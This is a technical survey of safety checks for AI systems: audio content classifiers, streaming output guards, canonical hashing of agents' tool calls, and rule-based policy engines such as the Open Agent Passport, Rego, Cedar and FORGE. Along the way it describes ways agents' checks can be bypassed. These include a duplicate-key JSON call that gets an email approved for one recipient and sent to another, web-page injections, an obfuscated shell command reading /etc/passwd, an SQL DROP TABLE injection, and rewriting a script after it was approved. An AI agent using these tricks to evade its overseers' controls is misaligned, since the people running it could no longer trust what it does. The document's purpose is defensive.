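The last clip is a missed violation. If either score is just under its threshold, the clip passes, however high the other score is. If each test caught 90 percent of the clips it should catch, and their errors were independent, a rule that required both tests to flag a clip would catch only 81 percent.

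The operator ranks the rules by priority and assigns each an action: allow, block or send to a person for review. An audiobook service could permit a child's voice and block it only when it is combined with sexual content. It could change that rule later without retraining either model.

SoundGuard can match only voices on its list. If someone cloned the voice of a company's finance director to request a payment, SoundGuard would probably find no match, although TextGuard might still detect the fraud. SoundGuard can also match a legitimate clone, such as one an actor has licensed of their own voice. The match is correct, but the audio doesn't show that the actor consented, so the operator has to supply that fact from its own records.

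### How well the combined check works

The same team built a test set, AudioSafetyBench, with over 10,000 labelled clips covering 17 languages and more than 50 speakers. They based its harm categories on the published policies of more than 20 audio platforms. They also included harmless clips that might be wrongly blocked, such as sirens in a film. Three annotators reviewed the examples, and the team kept only those that all three agreed on. This makes the labels reliable but removes the disputed cases, so accuracy would probably be lower on real traffic.

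On the speech clips, an answer counts as correct only if the system gets both the voice and the content right. The table compares AudioGuard with two general models prompted to act as judges.

| System | Voice and content both right | Content right | Seconds per clip, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 0.832 | 0.936 | 1.423 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.357 | 0.934 | 3.245 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.289 | 0.846 | 2.542 |

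Gemini 3 judged the content about as well as AudioGuard did, so nearly all of its deficit comes from identifying the voice. The prompt asked each general model to name the celebrity, and the team marked the answers by exact string matching. SoundGuard had the advantage of choosing from a list it was trained on. GPT-Audio may also have declined to answer. According to ConductAtlas' *GPT-4o System Card PDF*, a summary of OpenAI's 2024 safety report on an earlier voice model, that model refused to identify speakers in about 98 percent of the cases where it should refuse. If GPT-Audio behaves similarly, part of its low score comes from refusals meant to protect privacy.

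The published tables also conflict. For all six systems in the comparison, the joint score on the speech clips equals the voice-only score to three decimal places. That would mean no system ever got the voice right and the content wrong, which is hard to believe of Audio Flamingo 3, which judged the content correctly only 52 percent of the time. On a separate set of clips made with ElevenLabs, AudioGuard's joint score is 0.890 while SoundGuard alone scores 0.790, which is impossible if a joint success requires the voice to be right. AudioGuard is probably still well ahead at recognizing voices, but the size of its lead is uncertain, and all these numbers come from its own team.

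The times aren't directly comparable either. The team ran AudioGuard on its own graphics processor but accessed Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio over the internet, so the times for those two models include network delay. A developer choosing between a local guard and a hosted one would experience that difference, but it does not show that AudioGuard needs less computation.

All these results use a threshold of 0.5 for every score. Average accuracy across AudioSafetyBench was 0.866 at 0.5, 0.823 at 0.3 and 0.809 at 0.7, so small errors in setting the threshold reduce accuracy only slightly. At 0.1 or 0.9, accuracy fell to about 0.4 or lower. Background noise lowered AudioGuard's score on the speech clips from 0.832 to 0.793.

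Language made a bigger difference. TextGuard, whose training labels were all in English, had an F1 score of 0.862 in English, 0.692 in French and 0.562 in Hindi. *AudioGuard* presents this as good transfer because the untrained base model did worse in every language, but the check is still much weaker in Hindi than in English.

### Checking output before it is complete

AudioGuard's 1.4 seconds matter a great deal when a person is on the phone to a voice agent, though they would hardly matter for a finished clip waiting to be published. Chatbots and voice agents usually stream their replies, showing or playing the beginning while the model is still producing the rest. A check on the whole reply then comes too late to protect the user.

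Researchers have mostly studied this problem in text. Published checks differ in how much text they need before they run, and in whether they assess what the model has already written or what it is likely to write next.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Stream Qwen3Guard, which labels each token (a word or piece of a word) safe, controversial or unsafe as a language model writes it. It flags a reply only after two bad tokens in a row, so one stray label doesn't stop a harmless reply.

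To train the guard, the team had to find where each harmful reply first became harmful. Several models wrote continuations from each point in the reply. The team marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate model, given only the text up to that point, also classified it as unsafe. In nearly 86 percent of 813 harmful replies, the guard's first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the harm. Detection was harder when the output included the model's informal reasoning before its answer, with the guard detecting the harm within 128 tokens about 67 percent of the time.

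*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks a language model's output one sentence at a time, because a single token carries little meaning. It holds the newest sentence in a buffer while a guard model checks it together with everything before it. The language model writes the next sentence in the meantime, and the user sees only sentences that have passed.

SentGuard caught 90.5 percent of harmful replies within their first two sentences, averaged over five test sets. Stream Qwen3Guard averaged 69.6 percent on the same sets, calculated from the published figures. Excluding the test set that Yu and colleagues built themselves narrows the gap, with averages of 90.7 and 77.8 percent.

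SentGuard wrongly flagged 7.41 percent of safe replies on average, but 15.2 percent on one of the sets. Because sentences are counted from the start of the reply, a reply that turns harmful only in its fifth sentence counts as a failure at two sentences unless the guard has flagged it by then.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard called StreamGuard to forecast whether a partial reply is likely to continue harmfully. The paper's example is a reply that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A guard that judges only the text so far may pass it because it contains no instructions yet, but most ways of finishing the sentence would be harmful.

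For training, four language models each wrote four continuations from a given point, and an existing guard model scored each completed reply between 0 and 1. The target for that point is the average:

estimated risk = (1/*M*) · (*o*₁ + *o*₂ + … + *o*ₘ)

where *M* is the number of continuations, here 16, and *o*₁ to *o*ₘ are their harm scores. If 12 of them scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the target would be 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this number directly, so it does not have to write any continuations when it is in use.

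Kavumba and colleagues tested it on the same 813 harmful replies the Qwen team used. They counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the sentence the annotators had marked. Both guards in the table have 8 billion parameters, and Stream Qwen3Guard runs in strict mode, which treats "controversial" as unsafe. The last column comes from a separate test on safe replies that resemble harmful ones.

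| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream Qwen3Guard | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 replies, and Stream Qwen3Guard missed about 64. "On time" is a generous label because it includes flags on the last word of a harmful sentence, when a user watching the words appear has already read the rest. All 813 replies are harmful, so the first three columns do not show false blocks and mean little without the last column.

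Kavumba and colleagues made StreamGuard's forecasts more cautious by training it on the worst of the continuations instead of the average. It then caught 95.1 percent of unsafe replies on time and missed 3.8 percent, but it flagged 6.8 percent of the safe replies. A forecasting guard can also stop a reply that was about to turn into a refusal.

No published test compares all three systems, so none is clearly best. SentGuard and StreamGuard each beat Stream Qwen3Guard, but in different experiments with different definitions of early detection.

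### A delay or an interruption

An operator that streams output must either hold it until a check finishes or release it and stop it partway if necessary. Holding it makes everyone wait, including the large majority whose replies are fine. If the output is released before the check finishes, someone may read or hear the start of something forbidden.

For text, the wait can be short. SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, the average reply had 16 sentence chunks of about ten tokens each. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds (16 × 36). Checking each chunk while the model wrote the next added 36 milliseconds in total, at speeds up to 160 tokens per second. The user must also wait for the model to finish the first chunk, which takes half a second at 20 tokens per second and about a sixteenth of a second at 160.

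Kavumba and colleagues timed StreamGuard and other token-level guards at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Their example language models took longer than that to generate each token, with the difference ranging from slight to large. An operator could therefore hold back each token until the guard had checked it, adding almost no delay, but would still have released any harmful words that came before the guard raised a flag.

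Speech takes longer to play than text takes to appear, which can leave time for checking. Suppose a voice model speaks at 150 words a minute and generates sound three times as fast as it plays. A ten-word sentence then lasts four seconds and is ready after 1.3 seconds. If a check takes 1.4 seconds, as AudioGuard's did, the listener hears the first sentence after about 2.8 seconds. The second is ready and checked at about 4.2 seconds, well before the first finishes playing at 6.8. The listener notices no further gaps, but the initial wait returns every time the agent replies, and almost three seconds of silence in a phone call can make a caller ask whether anyone is still there.

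The operator could fill the wait for a safety check with a short harmless phrase. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, a model for live voice conversation, can say something like "let me check that" before its main answer. OpenAI offers this so that users know the agent is working, but the phrase would also give the check a second or two to finish.

Cutting speech off avoids the initial wait, but the voice keeps talking while the check runs. At 150 words a minute, a 1.4-second check lets three or four more words through. False flags also disrupt speech more than text, because the agent goes silent mid-sentence. If a guard wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of safe replies and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 9.5 percent of calls with 20 safe replies.

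The choice should depend on how harmful the first few words could be. Holding speech back makes sense for sexual content in a child's voice, where even a fragment does harm. For a rule against discussing competitors' prices, stopping the agent late is good enough, and letting it finish the sentence and change the subject might be kinder. An operator can also use both methods, delaying speech only in risky conversations.

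### Why sentence checks do not transfer directly to sound

SentGuard divides text at punctuation, which speech doesn't have, and sounds such as a scream or gunfire have no sentences to divide. Yu and colleagues tested only text, and they note that unsafe content in audio may develop continuously, so it needs different units and training labels. The tests of Stream Qwen3Guard and StreamGuard also used only text.

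One substitute is to check overlapping windows of sound. If each window lasts *w* seconds and a new one starts every *h* seconds, any sound no longer than *w* − *h* falls entirely inside at least one window. For example, if two-second windows start every second, at least one will contain the whole of a one-second scream. This requires more computation, because the guard processes each second of sound twice. AudioGuard takes 1.4 seconds per check, so one copy could not keep up with a new window every second.

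The cues also take different lengths of audio to detect. A gunshot lasts a fraction of a second, recognizing a particular voice probably takes longer, and a false claim may take a whole sentence. A guard for live speech could score short windows for sounds, keep a running transcript for the words, and reuse the voice score from earlier in the reply, since the voice should rarely change. A rule that combined voice and words could then trigger as soon as the last score it needed passed its threshold. Nobody appears to have published timing or miss rates for this arrangement.

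Transcription adds its own delay because speech recognition often needs the following words to identify what a speaker just said, so the text of the last second may still change. If the voice agent writes its reply as text and then converts it to speech, the operator can run a text guard on the script before any audio exists. This removes the recognition errors and most of the delay in checking the words. The audio would still need its own check, because a speech generator can add a laugh or a moan, or drift into another voice, without any change in the script.

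### Checks that OpenAI runs during live speech

Developers have had to plan for models drifting into another voice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* lists unauthorized voice generation among the risks the company evaluated before launching GPT-4o's audio features in 2024. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI allowed only a preset list of voices and enforced it by running a classifier on the streaming output. The classifier's task is easier than SoundGuard's because it only has to decide whether the sound still matches an approved voice. It can therefore also stop an imitation of a private person who is on no list of celebrities. The method would not work for a cloning service, whose customers all bring new voices.

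The same summary reports that OpenAI's 2024 limits on erotic and violent speech did not cover nonverbal vocalizations or sound effects.

*Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), OpenAI's May announcement of GPT-Realtime-2, states that classifiers run over live sessions and can halt some conversations that break OpenAI's content rules. This suggests that the check interrupts conversations rather than delaying them, although OpenAI does not rule out a short buffer. OpenAI does not specify whether the classifiers examine the sound, the transcript or both, and it gives no figures for timing, misses or false halts.

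Developers can add their own guardrails through OpenAI's software kit for building agents. To find out how much a caller would hear before the agent is cut off, a developer has to measure it, for example by having the agent read test scripts with a forbidden phrase at a known second and recording when the sound stops.

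## Turning a proposed action into a form that can be checked

A tool call reaches the checker as text. A model can write the same request in many ways, and two programs can interpret the same text differently. The checker therefore has to determine what a call means before applying any rule to it, and the software that executes the call has to use the same interpretation.

### One email, from text to execution

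Suppose the shop's agent wants to tell a customer about her refund:

```json
{
  "tool": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "maria@example.com",
    "subject": "Your refund",
    "body": "We have refunded $180."
  }
}
```

A careful system takes this call through six stages:

1. A parser turns the text into named values. If the text is not valid JSON, the call stops here.
2. A validator compares the values with a *schema*, a description of the input that the tool accepts. This tool's schema might require three text fields, one of them shaped like an email address, and allow no others.
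3. Another program rewrites the call in its *canonical form*, the single standard version that all equivalent calls share.
4. Another program computes a cryptographic hash of the canonical form, so a call with one letter of the address changed would have a different hash.
5. The policy engine checks the canonical form. If the policy permits the email, the engine issues an approval that contains the hash.
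6. The mail program computes the hash of the call it is about to run, and refuses unless it matches the approval.

Under simple rules, the canonical form of this call is one line:

```json
{"arguments":{"body":"We have refunded $180.","subject":"Your refund","to":"maria@example.com"},"tool":"send_email"}
```

The line has no extra spacing and its fields are in alphabetical order, so the line and its hash would be the same even if the model had put the body first. The policy engine must also sign the approval, because an agent that could write its own approvals could attach a matching hash to any email. Without the final comparison, the agent could get approval for the email to Maria and then send a different one.

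### A well-formed call can still be forbidden

The schema catches a missing recipient or a number in the subject field, but it would accept an email addressed to a stranger. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIRGuard* that an email address can be valid, and even appear in a document the agent has read, without being an authorized recipient.

The same schema language, JSON Schema, can express some policy rules, such as restricting a field to a list of values or setting a maximum for a number. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) uses it as its policy format. A schema that listed the shop's customers as the allowed recipients would stop the email to the stranger, but it would still check only the contents of the call, which don't include who asked for the email.

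### One string, two recipients

A model might write the recipient twice, by mistake or because a web page told it to:

```json
{"to": "maria@example.com", "to": "eve@example.net", "subject": "Your refund", "body": "We have refunded $180."}
```

A proposed email may contain the recipient field twice, first with Maria's address and then with Eve's. If the policy engine keeps the first value and the mail program keeps the last, the engine approves an email to Maria and the mail program sends it to Eve.

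The JSON standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), recommends but does not require unique names within an object: they "SHOULD be unique". According to the standard, when a name is repeated, many programs report only the last value, some raise an error, and some return every value. *JSON Lesson* (2013) explains that in JavaScript the last value overwrites the earlier ones. Hatlen (2017), in *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, reported that the MySQL database kept the first value and discarded the rest.

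Crockford (2013), in *JSON Duplicate Keys*, proposed that parsers reject repeated names, or at least take only the last. Crockford had written an earlier version of the JSON standard, but the 2017 version kept the looser wording. Fótyék (2025), in *RFC Errata*, reported that this wording conflicts with a parallel JSON specification, and a reviewer rejected the report the next day.

Hashing the raw string does not solve the problem, because the engine and the mail program get the same hash even though they parse different recipients from it. If each instead hashes the canonical form its own parser produces, the hashes differ and the mail program rejects the message. It is simpler to give the mail program only the canonical form that the engine checked, which contains one recipient.

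### One strict parser

The safest remedy is to use a single strict parser at the enforcement point, reject anything ambiguous, and make every later stage work from that parser's output. When a call names two recipients, rejecting it is better than choosing one, because the text doesn't show which one the agent meant. A well-behaved agent can then send a corrected call.

*The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) defines a restricted version of JSON that forbids repeated names. Protocols that use it can require receivers to reject messages that break its rules. The parser has to decode the names before comparing them, because JSON allows `"\u0074o"` as another spelling of `"to"`, and a search of the raw text for a second `"to"` would miss it.

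Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman build on this restricted version in RFC 8785, *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*. Their scheme removes the spacing between elements, sorts names at every level, and writes each number in one fixed way, so 4.50 becomes 4.5. It leaves lists in their original order, since that order can matter. A program that uses the scheme to verify signed data must abort if the data fails any check. RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an official internet standard, but several open-source implementations exist.

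The scheme uses a common number format that cannot represent every whole number above 9,007,199,254,740,991. For example, account number 9007199254740993 would become 9007199254740992. The two accounts would then have the same canonical form, so an approval to pay one would match a payment to the other. Both documents tell developers to write such values as text, in quotation marks.

A schema for tool calls should reject unknown fields. Bray's restricted format suggests that receivers ignore them, so that a protocol can gain new fields without breaking old software. That suits ordinary protocols better than action checks, because a policy engine that ignored a `"bcc"` field used by the mail program would approve an email with a hidden recipient.

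### Faramesh and the trailing space

RFC 8785 treats two calls as the same only if they contain the same data, so "ok" and "ok" followed by a space remain different strings. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system of the same name for authorizing agents' actions. The system is meant to go further by giving one canonical form to all calls that would have the same effect.

Faramesh's canonical form has seven fields: the person or agent behind the action, the target system, the operation, the resource it affects, the parameters, the possible scale of the impact, and the context. Faramesh also fills in default values and replaces synonyms with standard terms. In one of Fatmi's examples, a tool call to "deploy" a payments service, another to "release" it, and an English sentence asking for the same thing are all converted to the same canonical form.

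The paper's email example starts from this call:

```json
{"tool":"email.send","to":"a@x.com","subj":"hi","body":"ok"}
```

One variant lists the same fields in a different order. Another has a space after "ok" and an extra field, `"meta":{"x":null}`. Faramesh reduces all three versions to the line above and gives them the same hash. RFC 8785 would produce identical output only for the two that differ just in field order, and it would put the body first.

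Nobody reading this email would miss the space, but if the body were a temporary password, the space could be part of it. Trimming could be worse with a tool that deletes files. On Linux, "report" and "report" with a space at the end are two different files, so the tool could delete the wrong one.

Dropping empty fields as a general rule is riskier. In many interfaces, a request to update a customer's record leaves the phone number unchanged if the phone field is missing, but erases it if the field is `null`. A canonicalizer that removed every `null` would give both requests the same hash.

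A designer should not simplify a field if the tool would ever behave differently with the original and simplified versions. Fatmi's consistency test produced the same hash in all 10,000 runs, but a canonicalizer that discarded the recipient would also have passed. The test set should also include pairs of actions that differ in one meaningful detail, such as the recipient, and check that their hashes differ. The canonical email printed in the paper would fail one such test. It omits the sender, although the seven-field form includes it, so identical emails from two agents would get the same hash.

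Even careful rules will sometimes simplify too much, so it is safer for the mail program to send the canonical version than the agent's original. A bad rule could then damage an email, but the program would still send only text that had been checked.

### Running only the approved call

In Faramesh, the program that carries out actions accepts one only if it comes with a signed approval for that action's hash. Approvals also expire, because the facts behind a decision can change. Fatmi tried to bypass the approval check by calling a tool directly, reaching it through a different software library, and reusing an old approval for a new action, and all 10,000 attempts of each kind failed.

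In the same paper, Fatmi reports that Faramesh's "coverage" was 0.9993 in normal operation. By the paper's definition, that means about 7 in every 10,000 execution attempts ran without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose, but this doesn't explain why any of them ran.

The hash can also prevent accidental repeats. By default, Faramesh carries out the action for each hash only once, and a test with a million duplicate requests produced no double executions. This is useful if an agent retries a refund after a network error. But if a shop sent Maria the same reminder in two different weeks, Faramesh would block the second one unless the shop's policy allowed repeats or the canonical form included a date or request number.

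Producing the canonical form, applying the policy and recording the result took a median of 2.24 milliseconds in total, and no more than 9.61 milliseconds for 95 percent of decisions. Fatmi measured this on a single Apple M1 computer with artificial requests and 256 policies. The paper comes from Faramesh Labs, the company developing the system. A checker on another server would add network delay, but Yuan and colleagues put a typical model response at between 1 and 30 seconds, so a user would hardly notice even a much slower check.

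### Judging the effect or searching the text

AIRGuard reduces each call to the capability it uses, its target, its expected effect, and the source that most influenced the agent to propose it. For the email to Eve, these might be "send a message", Eve's address, "customer information leaves the shop", and the web page that suggested her. The tool call contains the address, but AIRGuard has to infer the effect and trace the source through what the agent read earlier. It then checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy authorizes the action, since a web page can give the agent information but not authorization.

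Aegis, the system that Yuan and colleagues describe, extracts every string from a call's arguments, including strings nested up to 32 levels deep, and searches them for 22 patterns associated with attacks or leaks of private data. If the arguments go deeper than that or contain more than 10,000 strings, it marks the call as suspicious. Because the search doesn't depend on what each field means, it can catch a dangerous command hidden in a field called "notes". It works less well for the email to Eve, since an ordinary sentence sent to the wrong person may not match any pattern.

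Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on AgentTrap (91 attacks and 50 legitimate tasks) and DTAP-150 (100 attacks and 50 legitimate tasks). The table gives results for three of the four models they used.

| Test and model | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, AIRGuard | Legitimate tasks completed, no defense | Legitimate tasks completed, AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 3.3% | 88% | 84% |
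| AgentTrap, Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% | 5.5% | 88% | 84% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% | 9.9% | 94% | 94% |
| DTAP-150, Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 6.0% | 94% | 76% |
| DTAP-150, Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0% | 1.0% | 90% | 72% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.3-codex | 27.0% | 3.0% | 90% | 78% |

On AgentTrap, AIRGuard stopped most attacks with little loss in legitimate tasks completed. The tradeoff was much worse for Sonnet 4.6 on DTAP-150, where six fewer of the 100 attacks succeeded but the agent completed nine fewer of the 50 legitimate tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage an attack could do and how often attacks occur in practice.

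ARGUS, a defense that checks whether an agent's decisions rest on trustworthy evidence, allowed the same number of successful attacks as AIRGuard on AgentTrap with both Claude models. But on DTAP-150, agents guarded by ARGUS completed only 52 to 60 percent of the legitimate tasks.

When Qin and colleagues put AIRGuard's policy in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt without the rest of the guard, attack success on DTAP-150 fell from 22 to 17 percent. The full guard reduced it to 4 percent but also lowered completion of legitimate tasks from 86 to 75 percent.

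Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its own test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. All six were legitimate database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common attack. The team built the test from known techniques in much the same categories that Aegis's patterns cover, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. The two systems have not been run on the same test, so their scores cannot be used to judge which is better.

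### When an argument is a program

All these methods have trouble with a call like this:

```json
{"tool": "run_shell", "arguments": {"command": "python add_slide.py"}}
```

The call is well formed, and its canonical form and hash are easy to compute. A checker can use the hash to confirm that the command is the approved one, but can't tell from the fields what the script will do.

In one AgentTrap case, an agent was editing a presentation, and a script inserted a hidden note that it read from another file. ARGUS and another defense, MELON, let the script run. AIRGuard had given the agent permission to read, write and respond, but not to execute programs, so it blocked the script without needing to detect the note. The agent then reported that it could not complete the task.

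AIRGuard can also inspect a script for signs of danger, such as reading passwords or contacting an outside server. This helps against careless attackers, but in this case the text of the note was not in the script, and other scripts download or unscramble their instructions only when they run. Rice's theorem, a mathematical result, also shows that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do a particular thing. A checker can refuse every script it cannot analyze, but then it will also refuse many harmless ones.

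Even a short command can be written in a disguised form. In `cat${IFS}/etc/passwd`, the shell replaces `${IFS}` with spacing, so the command prints the computer's list of user accounts even though its text contains no space. Aegis has a pattern for this trick, but shells allow many other ways to write the same command.

Database queries are somewhat easier. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an agent whose task is to summarize customer feedback, but which an attacker tricks into sending this:

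```sql
SELECT * FROM users; DROP TABLE audit_log; --
```

A parser for SQL, the query language, would find two statements, the second of which deletes a table. A rule that allowed only a single SELECT statement would block this without banning the word OR. The rule would also have to restrict functions, because in some databases a SELECT can call a stored function that changes data.

Giving the agent a narrower tool is often better. The shop could replace `execute_sql` with `find_orders`, which takes a customer number and a date and inserts them into a query a programmer has already written. The agent can then do less, but the policy engine can determine from the fields what each call will do.

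A coding agent can't work this way, because it has to run code. Its operator can run the code in a sandbox that has no passwords or network access, and check any changed files before they leave the sandbox. The approval should also cover a hash of the script. Otherwise the agent could get `python add_slide.py` approved and then rewrite the file before running it.

Permitted calls can also combine into an unwanted outcome, as with the ten $90 refunds, and *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges this limit in a similar authorization system. If a policy allows an agent to write files and run scripts, the agent could write a harmful script and run it. AIRGuard keeps a history of the agent's actions and responds more strictly when the agent runs a script it just generated. This works only if both steps pass through the guard, and Qin and colleagues note that some agent frameworks run generated code outside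 the guard.

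## Deciding by written rules

Once the software reduces a tool call to its canonical form, a policy engine can compare the call's fields with written rules. The engine runs no model, so the same call, rules and facts always produce the same decision, and an administrator can find the rule that led to it.

### The $180 refund, step by step

The engine in *Before the Tool Call* belongs to a specification called the Open Agent Passport. Uchibeke gives each agent a "passport", a signed file that lists the kinds of action the agent may take (its capabilities) and its limits, such as a maximum payment. The rules are in separate *policy packs*, each for one kind of action. As of March 2026 there were 21 packs, five of them for financial operations.

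Suppose the shop's agent has a limit of $100 per transaction and proposes the $180 refund from earlier. The engine checks these conditions in order and denies the call at the first failure:

1. The passport must be active. An administrator who suspends it stops all the agent's governed actions at once.
2. The passport must list refunds among the agent's capabilities.
3. The engine must find a policy pack for refunds.
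4. The passport must meet the level of identity verification that the pack requires. The sample refund pack requires level L2, which means a verified GitHub account.
5. No rule in the pack may fire. The $180 refund breaks the $100 limit, so the engine denies it here and returns the code `oap.limit_exceeded`, which lets the agent tell the customer what went wrong.

With a $500 limit, the engine would then test the currency and the reason code. If the refund passed both tests, the engine would escalate it if the passport requires approval and allow it otherwise. Until the implementation supports escalation, developers who want a person's approval have to build that step into their own applications. As published, the approval setting also applies to the whole passport, so it would send a $5 refund to a person as well as a $500 one.

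Each rule in the pack gives a reason to refuse, so a call passes if the pack's author didn't anticipate its problem. The sample pack requires the amount to be a number but sets no minimum. A refund of −$180 is below every limit, and whether it does harm depends on the payment company's software.

The rules can compare numbers and look up values in a list, but they cannot loop or consult outside records. Every evaluation is therefore guaranteed to finish, and it runs quickly because a pack typically has three to eight rules. These restrictions also limit what a pack can enforce. For example, Uchibeke's sample passport includes a daily cap of $25,000, but the published algorithm could not enforce it by itself because it never adds up earlier payments. A draft of the next version keeps running totals.

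### Rego and Cedar

An organization doesn't have to use a format made for AI agents. Rego is the rule language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine that many companies already use to control their cloud systems. The shop's refund policy might look like this in Rego:

```rego
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.tool == "issue_refund"
  input.arguments.amount > 0
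  input.arguments.amount <= 100
  input.arguments.currency == "USD"
  input.arguments.reason_code in {"damaged_item", "late_delivery"}
}
```

`allow` becomes true only if every line inside the braces holds. If the call has no currency, the currency line fails and `allow` stays false. Unlike the Passport's pack, which describes what is forbidden, this policy describes what is permitted, so unforeseen kinds of call are refused.

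Amazon developed Cedar, which is also open source, specifically for authorization. Its rules name who is acting, what they want to do and what they want to do it to:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.amount_cents <= 10000 &&
  context.currency == "USD"
};
```

Cedar denies a request unless some `permit` rule matches, and a single matching `forbid` rule overrides any number of permits. Cedar skips any rule that causes an error, so a `forbid` rule that reads a missing field does not block the request. Checking the rules against a schema before deployment catches most of these mistakes.

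Rego can express more than Cedar, including searches through nested data. Cedar leaves out loops and other general programming features, which makes it easier for another program to prove facts about a set of rules, such as that no rule lets the refund agent delete an order.

### The Passport's speed and its contest

Across 1,000 requests to the hosted version of the Passport, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, and 99 percent took 77 milliseconds or less. Applying the rules took only about 15 of the 53 milliseconds. The rest went to fetching the passport, signing the decision and handling the web request. These times exclude the network delay between the agent and the service. Running the check on the agent's own computer took longer, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because each check started a new Python process.

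Under the contest's permissive policy, 74.6 percent of attempts succeeded. Of the 788 attempts, 202 never led the model to request a transfer. The other 586 reached the engine, which allowed 581 and denied 5. The 74.6 percent therefore measures how often people persuaded the model when the rules permitted nearly any transfer.

Uchibeke describes the restrictive policy, under which all 879 attempts failed, in two ways. In the comparison, he writes that the policy had zero capabilities. If so, the engine would deny every call at step 2, and the result would be predictable from the algorithm. He later describes the policy as permitting transfers to approved recipients within set amounts, which would make the result more impressive.

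The published counts don't fit the first description, in which the agent had no capabilities under the restrictive policy. The engine denied all 1,911 calls made under that policy, 150 of them because they were malformed. But it denied only 1,453 calls for an unknown capability across the whole contest, so at least 308 of the denials under the restrictive policy must have had another cause, such as a forbidden recipient. If the agent had no capabilities, the engine would have denied those calls before reaching such rules. The policy may have changed during the contest, or the description may be wrong.

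The contest had three levels between these extremes, presumably with more realistic policies. Subtracting the figures for the extremes from the totals leaves 1,940 decisions for these three levels, including 503 denials. *Before the Tool Call* gives no success rates for them and no false-block rate for any level. Every participant was trying to cheat the bank, so the contest couldn't have shown how often the engine stops an honest customer.

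### Payroll first, email second

A policy that judges each call separately cannot express some ordinary rules. An accounting agent may need both to read the payroll file and to email people outside the company. If it reads the file and then sends an outside email, it may be leaking salaries. If it sends the email first, the email can't contain anything from the file.

Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of the agent's history as well as the proposed action:

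π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent, *P* is the list of steps it has taken so far in the task, and *s*\* is the action it proposes. Σ holds facts the engine keeps about all the organization's agents together. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. It returns 0 if the agent is permitted to take that type of action and 1 if it isn't.

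For data leaks, Kaptein and colleagues propose giving each data source a sensitivity level. The engine remembers the highest level the agent has touched during the task, σₘₐₓ, and scores an outside message as

score = σₘₐₓ / σ_ceiling

where σ_ceiling is the top of the scale. Suppose the payroll file has level 4 out of 5 and the engine blocks at 0.5. An email sent before the agent opens the file scores 0 and goes out. The same email sent afterwards scores 0.8, and the engine blocks it.

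For this rule, the engine can store a single number and update it whenever the agent reads something, instead of rereading the whole history at each step. Other rules need only a step count or a note that a person has given approval.

One of the example policies blocks outside actions by high-risk agents unless the history contains a human approval. As written, it doesn't check what the person approved, so approval for one email would also allow every later email in the same task. Tying each approval to the hash of a particular action would prevent this.

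The shared facts in Σ matter when a rule concerns more than one agent. For example, a bank may keep its advisers' knowledge of a pending merger from its traders. If an advising agent has read the merger file, the engine can stop it from passing work to a trading agent, even though both agents are within their own permissions. The engine must record the first agent's access before the second agent acts. In the implementation that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the shared record can lag slightly when many agents run at once, so the engine may miss a violation.

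When several policies apply, their scores combine into the probability that the action violates at least one:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Two policies that each return a risk of 0.4 give a combined risk of 0.64, which is above a cut-off of 0.5 that neither reaches alone. The formula is correct if the risks are independent. If both policies react to the same payroll file, the formula counts one risk twice and blocks too much. Kaptein and colleagues expect most real policies to return only 0 or 1, which would avoid this double counting.

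The paper reports no experiments. Its example implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company two of the three authors are affiliated with. The implementation treats the scores as measures of severity because nobody has yet compared them with actual violation rates.

### Labels that follow data

The highest-sensitivity rule blocks any outside email after the agent has opened the payroll file, even an order for printer paper. A better rule would check whether the email contains or depends on anything from the file. *Information-flow control*, an older idea from computer security, attaches labels to data at the source and copies them to whatever the data influences. The engine then checks the labels at the destination.

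Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write such rules in Datalog, a language originally made for querying databases. Their system, FORGE, sits outside the agent and records messages, tool calls and results as a graph, with links showing which events may have influenced which. A payroll rule in this style might be:

```
Secret(X) :- SensitiveInput(X).
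Secret(X) :- DependsOn(X, Y), Secret(Y).
Deny(X)   :- ExternalSend(X), Secret(X).
```

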